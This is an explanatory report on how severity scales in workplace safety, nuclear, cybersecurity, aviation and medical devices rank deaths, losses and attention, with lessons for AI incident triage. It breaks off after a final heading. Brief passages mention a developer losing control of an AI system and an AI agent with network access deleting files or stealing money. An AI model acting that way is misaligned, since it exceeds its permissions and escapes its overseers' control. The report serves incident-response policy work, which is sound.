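# How Severity Scales Rank Deaths, Losses and Public Attention, and What AI Incident Triage Can Learn from Them

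## What does a severity grade decide, and what is it made of?

A severity grade is the level a scheme assigns to an incident to show how bad it was or could have been. Aviation investigators, medical device regulators, cybersecurity agencies and nuclear authorities all use them, and researchers and governments have begun to develop them for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Responders and officials cannot attend to everything at once, so they use grades largely for triage, which means a first sorting, on incomplete information, into incidents that need urgent action and incidents that can wait. A high grade may also lead to escalation, which means passing the incident to a higher authority or a faster process.

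Two British cyberattacks show how awkward it can be to sort incidents by severity. In June 2024 a Russian gang attacked Synnovis, which provides blood tests for London hospitals, with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. Two hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, The Independent reported, and health officials later confirmed that 170 patients had been harmed. One patient died, and the hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death. Health officials had never before publicly confirmed such a link, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). The other attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's factories for over a month in 2025. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, reported an estimated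 cost of around $2.5 billion, more than any earlier cyber event had cost the country.

Suppose both attacks had been reported to the same official on the same morning, with only one response team free. Deaths and dollars have no common unit, but by choosing where to send the team, the official would have ranked the two incidents, with or without a scale. The official would also have had to choose without the figures above. The trust's finding about the death came out a year after the attack, and the cost estimate for Jaguar Land Rover followed weeks of lost production. On the first morning, the official would have known only that blood tests had stopped in one place and assembly lines in another.

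### The parts of a scheme

Every grading scheme begins with a choice of which harms to count, and that choice can determine how incidents rank before anyone scores them. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that categorises cyber events, estimates an incident's total cost and the number of people affected. On that basis it put the Jaguar Land Rover attack in Category 3 of 5, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reported. Neither input gives special weight to a death, which counts as one more person affected.

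Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), made the opposite choice. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), its workbook for employers, defines a "damage only" category for lost production and broken equipment but excludes it, because the guidance covers only events that could hurt people. HSE did not write the workbook for cyberattacks. If its levels were applied to them, the Synnovis death would get the highest level and the costliest cyber event in British history would get none.

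The next part of a scale is its anchors, the descriptions or numbers that define each level. HSE's anchors are concrete. A "major" injury includes an amputation, a loss of sight, a fracture other than of a finger or toe, or a hospital stay of more than 24 hours. A "serious" injury leaves the person unfit for normal work for more than three consecutive days. Two supervisors could apply these definitions independently and mostly agree. The lowest level in the guidelines of Illinois DoIT, the state's information technology department, is vaguer. It covers an incident that is "more of an inconvenience", so the grade depends largely on who is inconvenienced and who fills in the form.

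Anchors can also set how far apart the levels are. On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), each of the seven levels is about ten times as severe as the one below, so a level 6 event is roughly a hundred times as severe as a level 4. Most scales only put their levels in order. Averaging their numbers treats the gap between a bruise and a fracture as equal to the gap between a fracture and a death.

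A scheme that counts several kinds of harm needs a combining rule to turn the separate scores into one grade. Suppose an incident scores 5 for bodily harm and 1 each for money, breadth (how many people or organisations it affects) and public attention. Its grade is 5 if the rule takes the highest score, but only 2 if the rule takes a plain average, in which case it ranks below an incident that scores 3 on everything.

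Some schemes avoid the arithmetic with gates, conditions that settle the grade or force escalation whatever the other scores are. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sets out eight criteria for sorting AI incidents into three classes: escalate, alert and discard. The opening criteria remove incidents that AI did not help to cause or that fall outside the scope. Then comes a gate for a short list of events:

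- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system
- a developer's loss of control over its system

Any of these escalates at once, whether or not anybody has confirmed harm. The gate is modeled on the list of diseases that countries must always report under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Any other incident escalates only if its harm reaches level 4 ("Severe") or level 5 ("Catastrophic") and spreads across borders. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can still produce an alert if it points to a systemic risk.

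The last part is the action or deadline that follows from the grade, without which the grade is only a label. HSE uses the level to decide who investigates. At the minimal level, a supervisor looks into the event and tries to learn from it, while at the high level a team investigates under senior managers or directors. Under the reporting rules that HSE described in 2004, employers had to report deaths and major injuries immediately, and had ten days to report injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days. HSE also warned them not to wait until they had finished investigating before they reported.

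### Severity, risk, urgency and priority

People who grade incidents use several related terms loosely, and the confusion can change who gets help. Severity is how bad the harm is or would be, probability is how likely it is, and risk combines the two. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) give the example of a chemical plant. The risk of an explosion is greater if the plant stands in a densely populated area, because the consequences would be worse even if an explosion is no more likely there.

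A severe software flaw can therefore carry little risk if nobody is likely to exploit it. Security teams score flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A team that patches strictly in order of score ignores how likely each flaw is to be exploited, perhaps without realizing it.

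The usual tool for putting severity and probability together is a matrix. HSE's has five rows for the likelihood that an event will happen again and four columns for its worst potential consequence. A cut-down version, with illustrative values in the cells, looks like this:

| Likelihood of recurrence | Minor injury | Major injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Low | High | High |
| Possible | Minimal | Medium | High |
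| Rare | Minimal | Low | Medium |

HSE's example of a scaffold collapse shows how to read the table. The scaffold hits nobody when it falls, but it could have killed someone, so the column is "Death". If the same contractor has put up other scaffolds in the same way, another collapse is at least possible, so the row is "Possible". The cell where they meet is "High", so the employer has to carry out a full team investigation even though nobody was hurt.

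In that case, the employer graded potential severity, the harm that the incident could credibly have caused if it had continued. The realised severity, the harm that it actually caused, was nil. HSE insists that potential consequences and the likelihood of recurrence should set the level of investigation, because "it is often pure luck" that separates a near miss from an accident. The argument is strong when the aim is to prevent the next incident, but weaker when the aim is to get help to people now, because only workers who were actually injured need an ambulance.

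Potential severity also has a cost in judgement. Almost any event could have killed someone if enough else had gone wrong, so a grader has to decide which bad endings were credible. The matrix hides part of that decision. Its rows give the chance that a scaffold will fall again, not the chance that a falling scaffold will kill, and pairing the worst outcome with the likelihood of the event as a whole makes the risk look larger than it is. (Matrices have other faults too, some of which can reverse the order of two risks.)

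BMC's *Impact, urgency, and priority criteria*, documentation from a software vendor, defines urgency as how long it will take for an incident to significantly affect the business. A fault in year-end accounting software may have a high impact but low urgency if staff find it in March. For triage, it is more useful to ask how much harm a quick response can still prevent. No response could reverse the death at King's College Hospital, but other patients were still waiting for blood results, and each day of delay put more of them at risk.

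Priority is an incident's place in the queue. EGI, a European computing federation, defines it as "relative importance", usually based on impact and urgency, a definition taken from the service management standard FitSM. Illinois computes priority automatically from the same two inputs, uses it to set service levels, and calls it "the main indicator of severity". Confusing priority with severity matters little at an office help desk, but anyone who later reads the tickets as a record of harm will mistake a grave but non-urgent incident for a mild one.

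### One grade, several uses

A severity grade may be used to dispatch responders, trigger a legal duty to report, inform the public or compile statistics, and each use requires something different from the scale. Dispatchers need a grade within minutes and can tolerate a wrong one if somebody corrects it later. A legal duty to report requires criteria that a company's lawyers cannot dispute. The public needs a grade to mean roughly the same thing from one event to the next, and statisticians need that consistency over years.

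INES is the clearest example of a scale that suits one of these uses but not another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to tell the public how significant an event is for safety. It covers effects on people and the environment, on radiological barriers, and on the layers of protection meant to prevent accidents, so an event with no actual consequences can still get a rating. IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* rules out using the scale to trigger an emergency response or to compare safety performance between plants or countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event scale* says the agency does not require plant operators to use INES to classify events or notify outside authorities. Keeping INES out of emergency decisions makes sense because part of a rating depends on how much radioactive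 material escaped and whom it reached, and a plant's neighbours need a warning before anyone has measured that.

Statistics have their own weakness because they depend on when each grade was recorded. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents drawn from news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a language model assigns each incident's severity tag from three news articles when the incident enters the database, and that the system gathers further coverage for only four days. Later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A death that came to light after a year, as the one at King's did, would probably never change the original tag. That may be tolerable for counting what the press reports, but a regulator who used the tags to choose cases for investigation would miss the harms that take longest to come to light.

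Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and holding companies accountable. People stop volunteering their mistakes when the agency that receives the report can fine them. Severity grades have the same problem, because a company that expects a penalty at level 4 has an incentive to grade an incident at level 3.

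### What counts as an AI incident

Before anyone can grade an AI incident, somebody has to decide that it is one. The OECD's definitions, which Perset and Aranda set out after a review of more than 30 frameworks and laws, turn on whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

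- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same words, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so near misses count as hazards. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and they observe that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A rule that applies to "incidents" would therefore cover the AI equivalent of the fallen scaffold under Wei and Heim's usage but not under the OECD's.

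The OECD's list covers many kinds of harm, and counts both financial losses and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. But it has no anchors beyond words such as "serious", which Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define, as lawmakers have since found when writing reporting duties. It also has no combining rule and specifies no action. If an AI agent had carried out both of the British attacks, each would qualify as an AI incident, and very likely as a serious one, since a death and "serious harm to property" each suffice. The list would not help an official with one free team decide where to send that team.

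### When a ranking is wrong

A mis-ranking places an incident above another that is worse by the scheme's own stated purpose. HSE asks employers to grade the worst potential consequence, so an employer who used its matrix to rank a sprained ankle above the scaffold collapse at the empty site would have mis-ranked them. If the Cyber Monitoring Centre's purpose is to measure cost and breadth, it can rank a costly factory shutdown above a less costly attack that killed a patient without mis-ranking them.

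The next question is whether that purpose fits AI triage. The escalation criteria of 2026 show why the purpose has to be identified first. A grave AI incident confined to one country does not meet their severity test for escalation. That is reasonable in a scheme for international response, but a national regulator who adopted the same test would leave some of the worst domestic cases waiting. Timing can also make a scheme unsuitable. An AI triage desk has to act on first reports, so it cannot use a scale that needs a final death toll or a settled estimate of losses, even if that scale later ranks the same incidents well.

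## How does aviation grade an event in which nobody was hurt?

Aviation officials need a way to grade events without a death toll, because deaths give them very little to rank. European commercial operators had three fatal accidents in 2024, the most in recent years, and each killed one person, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025). Annual tolls also swing widely, so a regulator who ranked dangers by last year's deaths would be following chance as much as risk. *Keeping Score* (Werfelman, 2017) reported that European airlines had two deaths in 2016, against an average of 66 a year over the previous decade. Worldwide, airlines had fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024 but more people died, according to figures in EASA's *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (2026).

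Near misses and minor faults are far more common than accidents, which made up a tiny share of the roughly 690,000 occurrence records that European authorities collected over 2023 and 2024.

### Accident, serious incident, incident

The oldest sorting rule comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). An accident is an occurrence, between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it, that meets any of these conditions:

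- someone suffers a fatal or serious injury from being in the aircraft, from contact with any part of it or from its jet blast
- the aircraft suffers damage that weakens its structure or impairs its flight, and that would normally need major repair
- the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible

Annex 13 defines fatal and serious injuries precisely. An injury is fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident, so a passenger who dies on day 31 is counted as seriously injured. An injury is serious if it puts the person in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within a week of the injury. It is also serious if it breaks any bone other than a finger, toe or nose, damages an internal organ, or causes severe bleeding or damage to nerves, muscles or tendons. Second- and third-degree burns also count as serious, as do any burns over more than 5% of the body and verified exposure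 to infectious substances or harmful radiation. Annex 13 excludes injuries from natural causes and injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other.

A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. It differs from an accident only in the result, according to the annex. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safe operation.

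In the European Union, these labels determine which events must be investigated. According to an EASA presentation on reporting, national investigators must look into every accident and serious incident, with a few exceptions such as ultralights and drones. They must therefore investigate when two airliners miss each other by a few metres, even if nobody is hurt.

The labels are much worse at ranking events. In EASA's example, a ground vehicle hitting and badly damaging a parked aircraft counts as an accident, while a very close near-collision in the air counts only as a serious incident, even though it carries far more risk. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) reported that EASA had already made this argument when it was introducing its new scheme.

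### ICAO's five levels

Airlines and airports also assess hazards before anything goes wrong. ICAO's safety management manual offers them a matrix with five levels of severity, which ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) reproduces. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft. "Hazardous" covers serious injury, major equipment damage, or a loss of safety margin so large that crews cannot be relied on to do their jobs. "Major" covers lesser injuries and serious incidents, "minor" covers nuisances and the use of emergency procedures, and "negligible" means few consequences. None of these definitions mentions a single death, which falls between the serious injury in "hazardous" and the multiple deaths in "catastrophic."

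ICAO offers the matrix as an example for organisations to adapt. One adaptation in its guide fills the gap by putting a single death at the second-highest level. It also adds rows for money and reputation. Its top level includes multiple deaths, the loss of more than 30% of an annual budget, and sustained hostile coverage in the international media. An airline may have good reasons to plan for all three, but a safety regulator that used this matrix would rate a large financial loss to the airline as equal to a crash with multiple deaths.

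ICAO acknowledges that people using such matrices judge severity and probability so subjectively that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. It also reports that inspectors have found some users who "cook" the definitions or the data so that a hazard lands in the green zone, where no action is required, and others who consider only a harmless consequence.

### The European scheme, step by step

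The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) leaves the grader less discretion. National authorities have had to apply it to reported occurrences since January 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires them to grade the safety risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome". They must decide what the worst likely accident would have been, and then how close the event came to it.

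The grader first picks the most likely type of accident from the ten "key risk areas" in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*: airborne collision, aircraft upset (broadly, loss of control), collision on a runway, excursion from a runway, fire or loss of pressure, ground damage, collision with an obstacle, collision with terrain, other injuries, and security, which includes cyberattacks.

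The grader next estimates how many people could have died, using five bands: none, one, 2–19, 20–100 and over 100. The grader can usually choose the band from the size of the aircraft, which is available within minutes. An airliner with room for more than 100 passengers goes in the top band, and so does any aircraft over a heavily populated area or a chemical plant. The accident type and the band together give a letter from E, for no deaths, through I, M and S to X, for more than 100. A separate letter, A, means there was no likelihood of an accident.

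The grader then works out how close the event came by looking at the barriers that stood between it and the accident. The scheme recognises eight, in a fixed order, each with a weight:

| Order | Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2 | Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3 | Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
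| 4 | Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| 5 | Warning systems, and action on their warnings | 3 |
| 6 | Late recovery | 1 |
| 7 | Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8 | Low energy (ground damage, excursions and injuries only) | 1 |

The grader identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still intact. Earlier barriers don't count because they had already failed to stop the event. The total converts to a barrier score from 0 to 9. Each step covers about two points of weight, so a total of 1–2 gives a score of 1, 3–4 gives 2, and so on. A score of 0 means that no barriers were left and the worst likely accident happened.

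Unlike HSE's matrix, ERCS does not factor in how likely the event is to recur. That choice comes from an earlier industry method, in which the analyst rated the remaining barriers as effective, limited, minimal or not effective (Chakib, 2021, *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*). ERCS replaced that single rating with the list and its weights.

### A near-collision against a death

Suppose two large airliners come close to colliding, and one crew swerves at the last moment. Late recovery prevented the collision, and one protection remained. Each has a weight of 1, and the total of 2 gives a barrier score of 1. More than 100 people could have died, so the letter is X and the event scores X1.

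If a single-seat microlight crashes and kills its pilot, the score is I0, because one death was the worst likely outcome and it happened.

To compare the two, the grader uses the scheme's numerical equivalents. These are the values for barrier scores 0 to 5:

| Possible deaths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (over 100) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
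| S (20–100) | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| M (2–19) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| I (1) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| E (0) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The near-collision scores 100,000, although nobody was hurt. That is ten times the score of the fatal microlight crash (10,000) and the same as a crash that killed everyone aboard a 19-seat aircraft. If a warning system had kept the airliners apart with both later barriers still in place, the weight would have been 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the score X3, or 1,000, a tenth of the microlight crash's score.

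The scheme also has three optional colours. Red cells are worth 5,000 or more, yellow cells 50 to 1,000, and green cells 10 or less. An event therefore never has a worse colour than one with a higher number, which is not true of many risk matrices. Chakib suggests investigating red events immediately, considering yellow ones for investigation, and recording green ones in the database. Under these suggestions, the last-second near-collision and the microlight crash would both be investigated immediately, but the near-collision that the warning system stopped would not.

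The numbers contain some strong assumptions. If one possible death counts as 1, the other bands count as 0.1, 10, 50 and 100. These values are roughly proportional to the deaths in each band up to 100, but they stop rising there, so aircraft with 110 and 400 seats get the same letter. Each step in barrier score divides the value by ten. A barrier with a weight of 1 therefore represents roughly a threefold cut in the chance of disaster, and sound design, with a weight of 5, represents a cut of about 300 times. The annex lists these weights without deriving them from accident records. If last-second swerves work 999 times in 1,000, an X1 overstates the danger about a hundredfold.

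Adding the weights also amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is right only if the barriers fail independently. They often won't, for example when an exhausted crew misses the other aircraft and then reacts too late.

### Where the scheme ranks badly

The scale's clearest weakness is its treatment of injuries. An event with no possible deaths goes in the E band "regardless of the number of minor and serious injuries". Turbulence that breaks bones scores E0, or 1,000, whether it injures one passenger or 60, and a single death scores ten times as much.

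The annex is also inconsistent about the worst injuries. Its description of level I includes a "life changing injury", which the regulation defines as one that reduces a person's quality of life through loss of mobility or of physical or cognitive ability. But the table that assigns the letters is based only on possible deaths, and every case with none gets an E. An event that paralysed a passenger but could not have killed anyone is therefore yellow under the table, even though the description would make it red. The drafters plainly meant such injuries to count for more than a sprain, so a grader who follows the table ranks them too low by the scheme's own standard.

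When information is missing, the grader's assumptions can also change the score. A barrier marked "remaining known" or "remaining assumed" gets full weight, while one marked "failed assumed" gets none. In the near-collision that the warning system stopped, a grader who assumes that late recovery and protections would have held scores the event X3, 1,000 and yellow. If the grader assumes they would have failed, the weight falls to 3 and the same event scores X2, 10,000 and red. Early reports are missing a lot of information, so these assumptions matter more in triage than in a year-end review.

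Aircraft size is a quick way to estimate deaths but sometimes a poor one. Freighters get the same letter as passenger aircraft of the same size. The two deaths of 2016 occurred when a CRJ-200 carrying cargo crashed in northern Sweden. The passenger version seats about 50 people, so the crash would score S0, or 500,000, as much as 50 microlight deaths. There are reasons to grade freighters this way, since one might hit a town and officials can grade the crash without a crew list. Still, convenience seems a weak reason to rely on aircraft size when everyone knows how many people were on board.

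A grader can lower an event's ERCS score by considering a worse possible outcome. If turbulence breaks a passenger's leg and the grader treats the injury as the outcome, the event scores E0, or 1,000, which is yellow. If the grader decides that the real danger was a loss of control, and gives the barriers against it a weight of 9, the same event scores X5, or 10, which is green. This is possible because ERCS sets no minimum score for harm that has already happened.

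The level descriptions mention minor damage, substantial damage and destruction of the aircraft, but no other financial loss affects the grade. A computer failure that grounded every flight in a country for a day without bringing any aircraft near an accident would get an A, which is worth zero, however much it cost the airlines. This is because the scheme is meant to measure risk to aviation safety.

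### What the authorities do with the scores

EASA adds up the numerical values to see which kinds of accident deserve attention, and the totals can rank them differently from the death statistics. In the 2017 review, runway excursions ranked first for commercial airliners over 2015 and 2016, with 14 high-risk occurrences, as Werfelman reported. Aircraft upset ranked second with 12, although it had caused six fatal accidents in ten years and excursions only one. EASA cautioned that such a total "is not a risk estimation per se" but reflects how far the events were from the worst possible outcome. By the 2025 review, the key risk areas were aircraft upset, airborne collision and collisions on runways, according to AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025). These reviews feed into a continent-wide safety plan, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026*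 links each safety issue to the worst likely accident types it contributes to.

The 2025 review also gives the number of records at each common score, and these counts show why aviation grades barriers as well as potential severity. At least 172,000 records had an X, more than half of all those with a score. If authorities had graded on potential severity alone, most of these records would have been in the top band. The most common score was X9, which is worth 0.001 and describes a large airliner with nearly every barrier intact.

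The same counts show how little weak signals add to a total. Authorities gave about 38,600 records an X5, and their scores add up to about 386,000, less than the total for four last-second near-collisions. The roughly 54,900 records at X9 add up to about 55. Low-scoring records may still reveal a pattern, which is why EASA keeps them for analysis, but someone has to look for it because the sum will not show it.

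The law requires a score, but only 46% of the records from 2023 and 2024 had one. Another 13% were "pending", almost all from a single country, and the rest were blank. EASA found that authorities had graded about one in five of the scored accidents and serious incidents as low risk, which it had not expected. They had also scored more than 1,500 occurrences labelled "without safety effect" as X3 or X4, which are yellow. Some of these scores may be sound, because the labels and the scores measure different things, but EASA treats them as inconsistencies for the authorities to fix.

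None of this shows how often two graders would give the same event the same score. Chakib calls ERCS "less bias-prone" than the method it replaced but reports no trial in which several people scored the same events. The fixed list of barriers probably helps graders agree, but they still have to choose which barrier stopped the event. In a near-collision, the choice between a warning system and late recovery can change the score a hundredfold.

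### What AI does not have yet

ERCS works as well as it does because people in aviation had done most of the analysis before any particular report arrived. Officials know how aircraft kill people, with ten headings covering nearly all the ways, and they know what normally prevents each kind of accident and in what order. AI incident graders have no comparable list of accident types. An AI agent that gets access to a company's network might go on to delete files, steal money, shut down a hospital or do little at all, and it is hard to say which of these is the worst likely outcome.

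The number of seats on an aircraft limits how many people on board can die, and a grader can look it up. AI incidents have no equivalent figure. A faulty chatbot may put one user or several million at risk, and the developer may not know at first how many.

AI systems have barriers, such as permission checks, monitoring software and people who approve an agent's actions. But nobody has a long record of how often each one fails, so anyone adapting barrier scores to AI would have to guess at the weights. Aviation's weights are partly guesses too, but its authorities can check them against hundreds of thousands of new reports a year, most of them about events that hurt nobody. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents relies on news stories, and reporters seldom hear about a failure that a permission check stopped.

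## How do medical device rules grade injury and death?

Aviation's scheme puts a bruised passenger and a paralysed one in the same band if neither could have died. Medical device regulators need finer distinctions because most patients in the reports they receive survive. Manufacturers sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than 4.4 million device reports between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 13,587 involved deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*.

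### Five levels of injury

ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), is the international standard for managing device risk. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and severity as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard.

The standard leaves each manufacturer to write its own severity levels. ISO's companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, offers an example with five, which India's standards body reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023):

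| Level | What the harm results in |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic / fatal | Death |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
| Serious / major | Injury or impairment that requires medical or surgical intervention |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that requires no such intervention |
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |

These anchors depend on whether the damage is permanent and whether it needs treatment. A grader can usually check both in the patient's notes, but neither measures suffering. A cut that needs two stitches is "serious", while two weeks of severe pain that passes without treatment is "minor". The levels also ignore the number of people harmed, so one death and forty deaths are both "catastrophic".

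The guidance also gives a simpler three-level scale as an example, which puts death and "loss of function or structure" together in the top level. Blindness ranks equal to death on that scale but one level below it on the five-level scale, so two companies could both follow the guidance and grade the same injury differently.

Severity levels must not include any element of probability, which manufacturers estimate separately. They can split the probability of harm into the chance of a dangerous situation and the chance that it then hurts someone. Suppose a ventilator's software produces too much air pressure in one of every 10,000 uses, and the pressure injures one in ten patients exposed to it. The probability of injury is then one in 100,000 per use. Splitting the estimate this way avoids the overstatement built into HSE's matrix.

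Often nobody can estimate the probability, as with software failure, sabotage and poorly understood hazards, which the guidance gives as examples. Manufacturers must then evaluate the risk on severity alone. This cautious rule would apply to many AI failures. But if triage staff used it for every software fault that could conceivably kill, too many incidents would land in the top band, as would happen in aviation without its barrier scores.

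### American reports and recalls

US law sorts reportable events into deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent harm. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This rule covers near misses, and malfunctions make up most of the reports.

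A device counts as having "caused or contributed" to a death if it may have been a factor, even through user error or poor labelling. However, a company need not report an event if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a nurse or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device was not a factor.

Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report any of the three, so a death has the same deadline as a malfunction. The deadline falls to five work days when an event requires remedial action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". A company may discover that need from a single event or a trend analysis, according to eCFR's *in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*

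The severity of an event affects whom a hospital notifies. It must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten work days, but it normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer.

The FDA assigns another grade when a company recalls a product. FDA scientists first carry out a health hazard evaluation. They consider whether anyone has already fallen ill or been injured, who is exposed and which groups are most vulnerable. They then assess the seriousness of the hazard, its likelihood and its immediate and long-range consequences, as FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* sets out. The FDA uses the result to choose one of three classes, which eCFR's *General Provisions* defines:

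- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability of serious health consequences or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause harm.

Class II therefore covers both a product that gives many users a temporary rash and one that very rarely kills. The definitions give no numbers for "reasonable" or "remote", and do not specify whether the probability is for each user or for all users together.

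That ambiguity could reverse the ranking of two devices. Suppose an implant in 50 patients has a one-in-five chance of killing each of them, and a monitor in five million homes has a one-in-50,000 chance of killing its user. The implant would be expected to kill 10 people and the monitor 100. An official who considered each user separately could still put the implant in Class I and the monitor in Class II. The health hazard evaluation should prevent this because it covers the exposed population, but the wording of the classes does not rule it out.

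### European deadlines

The EU links its deadlines more closely to severity. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The deterioration can be temporary, so the definition can include a bad injury that heals by itself, which the American definition may leave out.

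These are the longest times that a manufacturer may take under each system, with the European deadlines as adopted in 2017:

| What the manufacturer learns of | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A serious threat to public health | 5 work days, if preventing harm requires remedial action | 2 days |
| A death | 30 days | 10 days |
| An unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 30 days | 10 days |
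| Another serious incident, including a near miss | 30 days | 15 days |

In the EU, an incident is reportable if it could have caused serious harm, but an actual death shortens the deadline. The EU later used similar tiers in its AI law. The device rules also let a manufacturer send an incomplete first report, and they require it to report by the deadline even if it is unsure whether the incident is reportable.

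Manufacturers do not have to report a side effect individually, even a serious one, if they have documented it in the product information and quantified it in their technical file. It falls under trend reporting instead.

### When minor harms add up

Trend reporting under Article 88 of the regulation covers non-serious incidents and these expected side effects. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), a draft guide, explains that the manufacturer compares events with thresholds in its own risk analysis. The manufacturer's surveillance plan must specify the statistical method and the observation period in advance.

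Suppose a company sells an adhesive glucose sensor, and its file predicts five minor skin irritations per million uses. Patients use two million sensors a quarter, so the company expects ten reports. The actual number will vary by chance. If the irritations are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives the chance of higher totals:

| Reports in the quarter | Rate per million uses | Chance of at least this many if nothing has changed |
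|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.5 | 21% |
| 16 | 8 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.3% |

With a 5% cut-off, 13 reports would not be a significant increase, but 16 would. Even 16 would require a trend report only if the increase also threatened the balance of benefit and risk. At 20 reports, the rate reaches one in 100,000, the boundary between "remote" and "occasional" in the example bands of ISO's guidance. The Commission gives a move from "remote" to "occasional", for a minor harm, as an example of when a trend report is necessary.

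The test is weaker for devices that few people use. A company with a tenth of the sales would expect one report a quarter. Two reports would also double the rate, but chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of quarters. The company would need four reports, quadruple the expected rate, to pass the 5% cut-off. A large company that tracks 20 kinds of minor harm with the same cut-off has the opposite problem, because it should expect about one false alarm a quarter.

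The company also supplies the baseline. If it had predicted ten irritations per million uses in its file, 20 reports would match its prediction exactly. Regulators who want to rely on this kind of trigger therefore need to check the baseline before incidents occur.

A trend report can cover a cluster, meaning several incidents with a shared cause that are graded together. In one of the Commission's examples, investigators trace an event to a raw material that the company also uses in another group of devices. If the second group has the same type of event and has reached its own trigger, the company adds the group to the existing report.

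### Money and publicity

None of these grades depends on financial loss. ISO's definition of harm includes property damage, but its standard excludes business risk, and the five example levels describe only injury. Under the guidance, manufacturers also may not weigh a remaining risk to patients against business or economic advantages. If a faulty scanner closed a hospital department for a month but every patient got prompt care elsewhere, the hospital's losses would not raise the grade.

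This helps triage because nobody has to estimate a financial loss before grading an injury, and a large loss cannot rank above a death. But disruption can hurt patients in ways that are hard to trace. After the Synnovis attack, cancelled appointments were a warning sign long before anyone confirmed a death. Rules that count only injuries linked to a device would have missed most of that warning.

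Publicity does not affect the definitions either, though it can affect who handles a case. Under an FDA recall manual archived in 2008, recall staff could classify Class II and III recalls without management review, but were to bring "unusual and/or potentially high profile" issues to managers' attention. ISO acknowledges that how acceptable people find a risk depends on whether it seems involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group, but it does not include these factors in severity.

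### Deaths filed as something else

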